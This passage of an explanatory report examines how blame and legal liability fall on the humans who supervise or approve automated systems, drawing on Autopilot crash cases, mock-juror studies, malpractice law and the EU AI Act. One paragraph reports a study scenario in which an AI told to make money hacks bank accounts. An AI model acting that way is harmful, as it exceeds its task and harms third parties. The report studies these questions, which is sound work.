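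No trial settled the question, because Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment. The Superior Court of Arizona, Maricopa County's *Sentencing Order* (2023) records that she received supervised probation on 28 July 2023. The term was three years, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), and the court could reduce the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed it. Prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". The defence argued that a fatal crash was a matter of time once Uber removed the second employee.

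Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family, as 12News' *Backup driver of self-driving Uber car takes plea deal for fatal crash* reported, and closed its Arizona operation, but Vasquez was the only person convicted. She is a less sympathetic example of a moral crumple zone than the pilots of Flight 447, because she could have looked at the road and for long periods did not. Managers had removed the second employee and left the recordings unwatched, but prosecutors did not make anyone defend those choices in criminal court.

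### A manslaughter case against an Autopilot driver

In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in Gardena, California, and hit another car, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. California prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter. According to NHPR, this is believed to be the first felony case against someone using a partially automated driving system. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation. The court later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution.

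Prosecutors did not charge Tesla. The victims' families brought civil claims against both the company and Riad, accusing Tesla of selling a defective car.

The kind of immunity Britain plans for users of approved self-driving cars would not have protected Riad or Vasquez, because both had a duty to supervise. Criminal law also has no equivalent of comparative fault. A court finds the defendant guilty or not guilty, though it may reduce the sentence because of someone else's mistakes.

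### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. Benavides died and Angulo was severely injured.

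McGee settled with the plaintiffs, and their claim against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami. In August 2025, the jury assigned 33 per cent of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These sums are Tesla's third of total losses of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

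The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had geofencing to stop Autopilot from working on that kind of road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. Business groups supporting Tesla reply in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that these features were not standard in 2019. They add that McGee overrode the car's safety systems by pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale that year would have prevented the crash.

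McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which seriously weakens the argument about braking. It matters less for the other two features, which would have worked earlier, either by keeping Autopilot off or by warning McGee to look up. General Motors had sold cars with both since 2017, in a system that watched the driver through a camera and worked only on mapped highways. That same year, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB urged six manufacturers, including Tesla, to detect inattentive drivers more effectively and to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Nobody can establish whether McGee would have left the phone on the floor if he had been driving without Autopilot.

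Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, holding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla, which had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

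The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of fault. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That argument is weak by itself, because a company can behave very badly and still be less than half responsible for an accident. A stronger argument is that in 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to let the widow of Jeremy Banner, who died in another Autopilot crash, seek punitive damages from Tesla.

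The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The limit would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation. If it counts the full $129 million, the limit would be $387 million and would not reduce the punitive damages.

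### Why the manufacturer paid in one case

The type of case explains much of the difference. Prosecutors in Arizona and California charged drivers who had plainly neglected their duty, while the Miami jury could divide responsibility between a driver and a company, though it still gave McGee twice Tesla's share. If Herzberg's family had taken Uber to trial instead of settling, a jury might have reached a similar division, and the crash might be remembered differently. Bereaved families also have a reason to sue the manufacturer, since few drivers can pay tens of millions of dollars.

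Warnings help manufacturers most when the injured person received them. In 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Tesla hit a median while on Autopilot. Jurors told Reuters that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not drive itself. Benavides and Angulo had not received a warning or agreed to anything. In its brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that a manufacturer need not warn of a risk as obvious as distracted driving. That may be correct as law, but a warning does little for a bystander if drivers predictably ignore it, and Uber's ban on phones had the same weakness.

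Marketing can reduce a warning's legal value. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the Miami jury that the name "Autopilot" itself showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Jurors also heard Elon Musk's public claims about the system, and Tesla called this unfair when it tried to overturn the verdict (Electrek, 2026). McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

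Vasquez could not make that argument. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks, told her about the system's limits and paid her because it might fail. Such training makes a driver safer but also makes a later lapse look worse. The effect of the name "Autopilot" on the Miami jurors is uncertain, because they also heard evidence about the missing features. California's Department of Motor Vehicles threatened to suspend Tesla's sales in the state over the name, but the company avoided the suspension in February 2026 after changing its marketing.

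The last difference is that Uber gave federal investigators the car's logs and recordings, which exposed the software's mistakes as well as the driver's. The camera inside the car had recorded every time Vasquez looked down, and headlines about a driver watching *The Voice* spread around the world in June 2018. There was no such footage of the meeting at which Uber decided that one person per car was enough. The video of the road misled viewers in the driver's favour by making the street look much darker than investigators found it to be.

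In the Florida case, the plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and had not known the material was there. *The Washington Post* reported that a hacker working for the plaintiffs had recovered it from the car's computer. A family or driver who could not pay for such a search would have to rely on the manufacturer's account of what the car had done.

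## How ordinary people divide fault between a person and a machine

The accidents and lawsuits described so far may be unusual ones that happen to fit the idea of a moral crumple zone. Experiments reduce that risk because researchers can show many people the same invented accident, change one detail, such as whether a human or a machine gave the advice, and compare the answers. Participants usually read a short description alone and online, so their answers better reflect first impressions than verdicts.

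### Drivers who take over from an AI

Joseph Avery tested the idea directly in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (2022). Thirty Americans eligible for jury service read about 16 accidents. In each one, an AI that was driving told the human driver to take over, and the car later crashed. Participants rated fault on a scale from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI"), with 50 meaning equal fault.

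The average answer was 12.5. Avery varied how often the AI handed over control, how difficult the conditions were and how long the driver had been in control before the crash. Some drivers did nothing for a whole trip, then took over in a torrential rainstorm and crashed soon afterwards. Even so, the average for each of the 16 accidents was below 28.

Participants might have been reluctant to blame software but willing to blame the people who made it. Avery therefore asked a new group of 30 to choose between the driver and the AI's developers (average 12.5), and another 30 to choose between the driver and the company (average 15.4). Another 35 people answered separate questions about fault, blame, cause and legal liability, and gave much the same answer to each. Those who blamed the driver generally thought the driver should be legally liable too.

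The groups were small, but the effect was so large that a bigger sample would be unlikely to reverse it. The scale is a more serious problem because it offered only two parties and conflated how much fault participants assigned to each with how certain they were. Someone who thought the driver was 60 per cent responsible could be quite sure that the driver was more at fault, and so answer close to 0. An average of 12.5 therefore doesn't mean that participants gave the AI an eighth of the fault. A jury applying comparative fault hears experts, argues about the evidence and can then divide responsibility in percentages, as the *Benavides* jury did when it assigned a third to Tesla.

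The drivers had also taken the wheel, in some cases half an hour or more before the crash, which is a good reason to hold them responsible, and an approver who clicks a button has done much less. Avery did not test how participants would judge a driver who took over from another person, so the car experiments can't show how much of the blame was due to the other party being a machine.

### A judge who approves an AI's recommendation

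Avery's second experiment did include that comparison, and its scenario is much closer to an approval gate. A court uses an expert AI to recommend bail, the sum a defendant must pay to stay out of jail before trial. The judge has to review every case and is ultimately responsible, but rarely departs from the recommendation. A 26-year-old Black man is charged with assault and battery, for which bail is more usually about $5,000. The AI rates him a high risk and recommends $40,000, and the judge agrees. He can't pay and spends a long time in jail before the charges are dropped. Researchers auditing the court later conclude that the decision may have resulted from racial bias.

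Half of the 130 participants read this version, and the other half read the same story with a human expert in place of the AI. Participants rated fault on a scale from 0 (the judge was definitely at fault) to 100 (the adviser was definitely at fault). The average rating was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a human expert. Participants divided fault almost equally between the judge and the human expert, but placed more of it on the judge when the adviser was an AI.

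The difference of about nine points is the best estimate in Avery's work of how much a machine's involvement adds to an approver's share of the blame. It is much less striking than the result for drivers. Participants in the bail study gave the judge only moderately more than half of the blame, although they were told in the story that the judge was ultimately responsible.

Avery then repeated the AI version with 80 new participants and told half of them about research showing that handoffs set the human recipient up for failure. The average rose from 38.3 to 49.4, nearly an even split. Answers also varied more in the informed group. Avery suggests that some people may have blamed the judge more after learning how badly people perform in this position.

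This result would encourage a lawyer defending an approver, but the evidence is thin. It was barely statistically significant, and participants heard only one account of the research, which was firmly worded. At a trial, the AI's developer could call an expert to argue that a competent judge should have noticed the error.

### Whether people look for a moral agent

Avery's explanation is that people look for someone who can act rightly or wrongly, and a machine can't. Elish's suggestion that blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation is less convincing here, because participants had no reason to protect an imaginary bail system.

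Participants in the bail study rated each party's moral capacity for the task out of 100, giving the judge an average of 63, the human expert 50 and the AI 18. Parties with higher ratings tended to receive more fault, as Avery had predicted, but the significance level Avery reports implies that moral capacity accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in fault. Avery didn't vary moral capacity on its own, so the correlation can't show that it affects how much fault people assign.

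This explanation doesn't easily account for the developers, who are people and can act wrongly but received as little fault as the AI did. Avery argues that a team or company doesn't look like a single moral actor, and that people have to fault the AI before they can fault its makers. That may be right, but then fault depends on being close to the accident as well as on being a moral agent.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* tests a different explanation, perceived autonomy, for a similar pattern. Participants held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when that person's teammate was an AI than when it was another human. If blame depends on moral capacity, people may keep excusing software however capable it becomes, but if it depends on autonomy, they may fault AI agents more as those agents act more independently.

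### Cars with two drivers

A larger set of experiments let participants rate the person and the machine separately instead of making them choose between the two. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described cars with a main driver and a second driver who monitors the first and can step in. Each driver could be a human or a machine. In one type of crash, the main driver was on a safe course and the monitor wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the monitor failed to intervene.

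When only the monitor made a mistake, participants blamed the monitor, whether human or machine. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version, gives average ratings of 87 out of 100 for a human monitor and 84 for a machine. People are evidently willing to blame a machine, even with a human in the car, as long as the human has done nothing wrong. Avery's explanation therefore needs qualifying, since a machine's lack of moral capacity seems to reduce the blame it receives only when a person is also at fault.

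The results changed when both drivers made a mistake. When a machine drove and a human monitored, as with Tesla's Autopilot, the human's average rating was 73 and the machine's was 57. A machine driver that made the same mistake with another machine monitoring received 68. A human monitor received almost the same rating, 74, when the driver was also human. In this experiment, pairing a machine driver with a human monitor reduced the blame on the machine without increasing the blame on the human.

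Avery's single scale could not have detected this difference, because anything that lowers the machine's share of fault on it raises the person's. The difference matters to an approver because assigning less fault to the machine makes the approver pay more when a court must divide a fixed sum. It may not affect an employer's decision about whether to discipline the approver.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In the first two of their five studies, Awad and colleagues found that participants rated the human's fault about 17 points higher than the machine's when both had made mistakes. When a later study presented the crashes as realistic newspaper articles, the gap was about 11 points. When the researchers repeated that study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was only 2.6 points.

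Awad and colleagues stress that the human received more blame in 33 of 40 demographic groups, and warn that juries may put too little pressure on carmakers to improve their designs. A gap of 2.6 points only weakly supports that warning. But the scenarios gave no details about the human's conduct, and a real trial may include evidence that increases the driver's blame, such as footage of the driver looking at a phone.

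Participants in these studies also seem to assign some blame to whoever the question mentions. In the 2018 version, they gave a rating of about 33 to a person who was only riding in a fully automated car when the machine failed to avoid a crash. They gave 36 to the makers of an ordinary car when its human driver made the equivalent mistake. A rating of 30 or so may therefore mean very little. Still, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, also conclude that people blame drivers who could not reasonably have avoided the crash.

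### When the machine gets more of the blame

Some experiments have found the opposite pattern. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Participants judged the AI more harshly than the user on every measure, including blame. They also rated the AI as much better able to foresee the outcome, with an average score of 68 out of 100, compared with 38 for the user.

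The user had asked for something ordinary and had no chance to stop the hacking. This resembles the cases in Awad and colleagues' work where only one driver made a mistake. If the user had clicked "approve" on a command to log in to a stranger's account, participants could have blamed them for that decision, even if the command was too technical for the user to understand. The experiment did not test this, but an approval gate could plausibly move blame from the system to the user in this way.

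How people assign blame also depends on what the machine is compared with. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* contrasts Awad and colleagues' results with a study by Franklin and colleagues, who found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation they tested. Both results could hold if people judge a machine more harshly than a human for the same bad driving but blame it less when a careless human is also in the car.

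People who blame the machine do not necessarily blame the company, which matters because an AI system has no money to pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* also describes an experiment based on publicised AI failures. When the failure involved a moral violation, participants thought the AI had acted more wrongly, but did not think the same of the organisation, programmers or users behind it. Awad and colleagues, by contrast, found similar ratings for the car and its manufacturer.

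### Doctors who follow or override AI

In malpractice experiments, researchers usually ask whether a doctor acted reasonably, without giving participants the option of blaming the AI's developer. These studies can show whether agreeing with the AI protects a doctor, but not how people would divide fault between the doctor and the developer.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two invented cases in which a patient was suing a radiologist for missing an abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. When the story did not mention AI, just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient. The share was nearly three-quarters when an AI had found the bleeding and the radiologist had disagreed, and half when the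 AI had also missed it.

A doctor therefore gets little protection from an AI that makes the same mistake. The drop from 56 to 50 per cent could easily be chance, and half of these mock jurors would still have held the radiologist liable. But overriding an AI that turns out to be right looks considerably worse than missing the same bleed without an AI.

Participants made these judgements knowing that the AI was right, which the radiologist could not have known. If most of a system's alerts are false alarms, overriding one is often the correct decision. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right. He found that telling participants about the AI's error rates made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. Where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, learning how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share of participants who sided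 with the patient from half to a third.

Whether a doctor reads a scan before seeing the AI's answer also affects how people judge a mistake. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a study of 282 participants that, according to Penn State, builds on the same team's earlier work. In the case they judged, the AI correctly flagged bleeding and the radiologist rejected its finding. About 75 per cent of participants sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's answer. That fell to 53 per cent if the radiologist had first read it without the AI and then again with it.

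Both radiologists made the same mistake and caused the same injury. Reading the scan independently may show more care, and some doctors will catch more errors that way. But answering first did not help the participants in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound trial, who still followed bad advice. A hospital could therefore adopt a procedure that makes its doctors easier to defend without making patients safer.

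Agreeing with the AI helped doctors more clearly in a study of treatment decisions. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a cancer patient whose doctor received AI advice on a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7, with higher scores suggesting a lower risk of liability.

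Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. The table compares the American results, regrouped by the dose the patient received.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | Tobia and colleagues, 2020 survey | Tacconelli and colleagues, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 |
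| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Non-standard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Within each survey, doctors who gave the same dose received higher ratings if the AI had recommended it. This pattern held up over time, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the advantage fell from 1.22 points for both doses in 2020 to 0.42 points in 2023, about a third of its earlier size. People may have become less impressed by AI, although the two surveys also recruited participants through different companies.

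The researchers also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts in malpractice cases. They were more lenient overall than the American public. Like the public, the physicians thought it more reasonable to accept an AI's recommendation of standard care (average rating 6.03) than to reject it (5.31).

These results give a doctor worried about being sued a reason to approve standard advice even when inclined to disagree. Tobia and colleagues point out that in the two highest-rated decisions in their study, the doctor accepted advice that was wrong for the patient. This is consistent with Avery's finding about the judge, because an approver can receive more of the fault than the AI and still be safer than a colleague who rejected its advice.

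### How responsible the overseer feels

Approvers also judge themselves. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. The drone ran into trouble ten times, and each time the overseer had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, an AI had ruled out two, four or five of the actions as unsafe. Those left with one action were in effect at an approval gate, since they could only accept or refuse the AI's choice.

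In the first nine situations, the AI left the correct action available. Participants with only one option made better decisions than everyone else, while narrowing the choice to four or two did not significantly improve decisions. In the last situation, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one failure. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

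People with one option felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had contributed less to it and understood less about it. But they did not hold the developer more responsible.

The study measured only how overseers judged themselves, and someone reading about the crash might have judged them quite differently. The judge in Avery's bail study had also accepted a single recommendation, yet received more of the fault than the AI. If the same is true of other approvals, people may feel least responsible in the kind of job where others are ready to blame them.

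Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by adding a "pseudo-choice", an alternative that gives the overseer no real way to prevent harm. The option to reject every action may have been a pseudo-choice, since it could not rescue the drone and participants hardly ever used it.

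## How liability law treats the person who signed off

A court dividing a loss has less freedom than a survey participant dividing blame. It can order payment only from a defendant, and only on a recognised legal ground. Suppose software at an English hospital recommends an insulin dose for a woman with diabetes and kidney disease. The developer trained the software mainly on patients with healthy kidneys, who clear insulin faster, so the dose is far too high. A doctor approves it, the patient's blood sugar collapses overnight, and she suffers brain damage, with losses of £1 million.

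She has five possible claims against four defendants.

| Defendant | Legal ground | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Negligence | She must show that a competent doctor would have refused the dose |
| Hospital | Vicarious liability | The claim fails unless the doctor was negligent |
| Hospital | Its own negligence, such as poor training | She needs evidence of how the hospital ran the system |
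| Developer | Product liability or negligence | She must prove what was wrong with the software and that it caused the injury |
| Regulator | Negligence | The regulator probably owed her no duty of care |

Lawton and colleagues expect an injured patient's lawyers to concentrate on the doctor and use vicarious liability to reach the hospital, which can afford to pay. A claim against the doctor needs less evidence than the others, and the doctor is the person most directly connected to the injury. England's 1987 product liability statute appears not to cover software sold without hardware. Where it does apply, a court judges the product as it was when supplied, so later updates don't count, and a producer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

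Lawton and colleagues reason from existing law and cite no case in which an English court has held a clinician liable for following AI advice. Their prediction is still sensible, because a lawyer who can win with one medical expert has little reason to also pay for an investigation of the software.

### Whether the doctor was negligent

A wrong dose does not prove negligence. Under *Bolam* (1957), doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must have a logical basis.

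Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, applies these tests to doctors who follow or reject a machine's advice. In one example, an AI tool fails to flag a brain tumour and the clinician orders no further tests. If the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the NHS, has recommended the tool, the clinician has at first sight acted reasonably. That protection weakens if the manual excludes that kind of patient or if other evidence contradicts the software. Berz also argues that the doctor may have a duty to investigate further when the stakes are very high and the software gives no intelligible reason for its output. A developer who makes an opaque product can therefore add to the doctor's obligations.

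The doctor in the insulin case has a weak defence because the patient's kidney results were on file. If the software had made a mistake that no test result could reveal, the doctor might well have a good defence. If that defence succeeded, the vicarious claim against the hospital would fail too, and the patient would have to prove one of the harder claims or go without compensation. The patient's lawyers therefore have a strong reason to portray the doctor as careless, even if they think the software was mostly to blame.

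Rejecting the advice carries a smaller risk. Berz argues that doctors have no general duty to follow a tool just because it is more accurate than the average doctor. But a doctor who departs from a validated and endorsed tool should be able to give a clinical reason. This fits the mock-juror studies, in which jurors judged doctors who rejected a recommendation of standard care less reasonable than those who accepted it.

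The outcome of a case could depend on what records were kept. English judges may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it had a duty to keep. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had not taken compulsory noise measurements, so the court looked more favourably on the evidence of the employee suing it. Berz thinks courts could treat missing AI records the same way. That would help the patient if the hospital had deleted the software's output, and it might help the doctor show what had been on the screen.

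### Whether the doctor could have checked

The negligence test assumes that a competent doctor can do the checking. Nicholson Price, a law professor and co-author of *Humans in the Loop*, doubts this. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price cited lack of time and automation bias, and said many physicians trained before anyone taught doctors how algorithms fail.

Price also points out that the right clinician may not be available. A tool that reads eye scans could bring specialist care to a town without an ophthalmologist, but not if an ophthalmologist has to confirm every result. If the town's general practitioner signs instead, that doctor may be no better at reading the scan than the patient is. English judges apply the standard of the job a person is doing, so the doctor's inexperience is no excuse.

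Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) warn in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* that physicians could take part of the blame for a workflow their hospital designed. They imagine a hospital that buys an accurate, time-saving system, reduces its physicians to reviewing the output, and then gives each of them more patients because reviewing is quicker. The physicians end up accepting whatever the system suggests.

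In England, the patient's better claim on those facts is against the hospital for its own negligence. To prove it, she would need staffing records, training materials and perhaps records of how long each doctor spent per case, all of which the hospital holds. If she can win by showing that a doctor overlooked a kidney result, she may never ask for them, and the court would then have no reason to examine the workload.

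### Who pays the £1 million

The strongest objection to calling the doctor a liability sink is that the doctor will almost certainly not pay. NHS hospitals belong to a state-run scheme that pays negligence claims arising from their employees' work, and a similar scheme has covered general practice in England since 2019. The money comes from the health budget, and the NHS usually doesn't try to recover it from staff. English law in principle lets an employer reclaim damages from a careless employee, as the House of Lords confirmed in 1957 in *Lister v Romford Ice*. Insurers responded by agreeing not to use that right except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct.

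American doctors are more likely to carry their own insurance, but they also rarely pay damages themselves. Kathryn Zeiler and colleagues found that doctors seldom paid out of their own pockets in Texas malpractice claims between 1990 and 2003. Vicarious liability also helps patients, because it gives them a defendant with money and saves them from working out which of several employees made the fatal mistake.

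This objection is right about damages. For most employed professionals, "liability sink" describes who a court finds at fault rather than who loses money. But the objection doesn't settle whether the hospital should bear a cost that the developer caused, and the sums involved there are far larger than any doctor could pay.

A hospital that has paid the patient can ask the developer for a contribution under a 1978 statute. It must first show that the developer was also liable to her, which brings back all the difficulties of suing over software. Even if the judge holds the developer 60 per cent responsible, the contract between the hospital and the developer can still change how much the developer pays.

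| Term in the software contract | Hospital finally pays | Developer finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| None on liability | £400,000 | £600,000 |
| Developer's liability capped at £50,000 | £950,000 | £50,000 |
| Hospital indemnifies the developer in full | £1,000,000 | £0 |

The 1978 statute allows such terms, although a court might strike down a cap it considered unreasonable. The patient receives £1 million in every row, and the doctor pays nothing.

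Developers also use disclaimers, which typically describe the software as decision support, tell users to rely on their own clinical judgement, and make them responsible for the result. A disclaimer does not bind the patient, who never agreed to it, but it can bind the hospital and help the developer argue that nobody should have expected the tool to be right every time. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), the health law professor Michelle Mello advises hospitals to negotiate around disclaimers that shift liability to users. She argues that hospitals are well placed to do so because many vendors want their business and patient data. A large hospital can probably follow that advice, but a small practice clicking through standard terms has much less bargaining power.

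Mello also expects tools with a person in the loop to create more liability for hospitals and clinicians than tools without one, because a lawyer can connect the error to something the person did. An opaque tool that performs badly might even attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because it is hard to prove that the opaque tool caused an injury.

### The learned intermediary doctrine

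In the United States, the doctor's involvement can also weaken a patient's claim against the manufacturer. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a company that makes a prescription drug or medical device usually fulfils its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The justification is that the doctor understands the product, knows the patient, and can pass on the relevant warnings.

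If the insulin case had happened in an American hospital, and the developer had clearly stated in the manual that the software overestimates doses in kidney disease, the developer could argue that it had warned the right person. The doctrine does not help a developer whose warning was inadequate. For example, Lawton and colleagues describe a doctor who doesn't know that a diabetes system is less accurate for some ethnic groups. If the developer knew this and left it out of the manual, the doctor could not have passed it on. The doctrine also does not defeat a claim that the design was defective, so the patient could still argue that the software should not have recommended a dose without checking her kidney results.

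American courts have not settled how the doctrine applies to AI, or when software counts as a product. The doctrine would be hardest to justify for AI where Price's criticisms are correct. A doctor can act on a warning that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy, but a warning that software is wrong in 4 per cent of cases does not identify those cases.

In 2024, the California Supreme Court made one part of the doctrine easier on patients in *Himes v. Somatics*, a case about a device for electroconvulsive therapy. Patients in California do not have to prove that a stronger warning would have changed the doctor's recommendation. They can instead show that the doctor would have passed on the warning and that a prudent person in their position would then have refused the treatment.

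### Losses that an employer does not absorb

Insurance pays damages, but it does not protect a person from a criminal sentence or the loss of a licence. England's state schemes do not cover a doctor's defence against criminal charges or in proceedings before the General Medical Council (GMC), the profession's regulator.

The case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor in Leicester, shows how severe these consequences can be. In 2011 a six-year-old boy, Jack Adcock, died of sepsis in her care. The hospital's computer system had failed, which delayed his blood results and disabled the alerts for abnormal ones, and the ward was short of staff. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015, and she received a suspended sentence. The General Medical Council persuaded the High Court to strike her off in January 2018, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August, partly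 because of the hospital's failings. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital. She had made serious mistakes of her own, including failing to recognise how ill he was, and the computer had not made any recommendation for her to approve.

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was looking for a sedative in a computerised medicine cabinet. She used its override function, took out a paralysing drug by mistake, and gave it to a patient, Charlene Murphey, who died. Vanderbilt dismissed Vaught within weeks and settled with the family. The state nursing board revoked her licence in 2021, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, for which she received three years' probation. Vanderbilt faced no criminal charges. Vaught said nurses there had to use overrides every day, but she also missed a warning on the vial, so an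 attentive nurse could have prevented the death.

Both cases show that an employer can settle the civil claim while an employee faces the other consequences alone, although neither woman was approving an AI's advice. The prosecutions of Rafaela Vasquez and Kevin Aziz Riad followed the same pattern in driving cases. Such prosecutions are rare in medicine, where lesser consequences are more common. For example, American insurers must report malpractice payments made on a doctor's behalf to a federal database that hospitals consult before letting the doctor practise there. If the patient settles with the hospital alone, the doctor may not be named in the database.

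Lawton and colleagues add that being involved in a serious error can lead clinicians to depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and even suicide. Many cope by learning what went wrong and helping to prevent it from happening again, which is difficult if nobody can explain why the software made its recommendation.

Consumers and freelance programmers have no employer to pay for their mistakes. Drivers are better protected because they must carry insurance against other people's claims, but a driver at fault usually can't claim for their own injuries. Lawton and colleagues note that in many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, and they expect a British driver would still be liable. In 2022, American regulators reported the same timing in a group of 16 crashes with stationary emergency vehicles. The handoff came too late to be useful, but where video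 existed, it showed that the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact, and so had an earlier chance to act.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

European law treats the human overseer partly as a safeguard that companies must provide. The AI Act applies its main oversight rules to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and software for hiring or credit scoring. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. *Article 26*, also published by the Commission, separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them.

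These duties resemble the conditions an approver needs for real control, except that neither article sets a minimum time for review or limits how many cases one person may handle. A regulator could treat time as part of "necessary support", but a hospital that trains its doctors well and then gives each of them 300 decisions a day could argue that it had complied. Some firms do less than that. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, teams asked to document their oversight tend to point to an organisation chart and assume it is enough.

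Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. The trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness is a weak remedy. Awareness could also hurt the approver in court, because an employer can cite the training as proof that the doctor knew the danger. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a name, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately. Checking separately should help more than working in pairs helped Skitka's students, although the same misleading picture may still fool both reviewers.

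The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the main high-risk rules, which were due to take effect in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The later date applies to most AI-enabled medical devices, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

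The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to exempt medical devices from the high-risk requirements, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains. The Council and Parliament rejected the exemption in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*.

The Act gives an injured patient no claim for damages. Giorgetti and colleagues argue that it influences liability indirectly, because making a physician the supervisor also makes the physician responsible for failures of supervision. But the same rules can support a case against the hospital, if it assigned supervision to someone without the authority to refuse, or against the developer, if the screen hid information the physician needed.

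Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months. Injured people often sue much later than that. The EU's new product liability law gives them three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. If a hospital keeps logs for only six months, the best evidence of what its doctor saw could be gone before anyone makes a claim.

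### When a human decision is really automated

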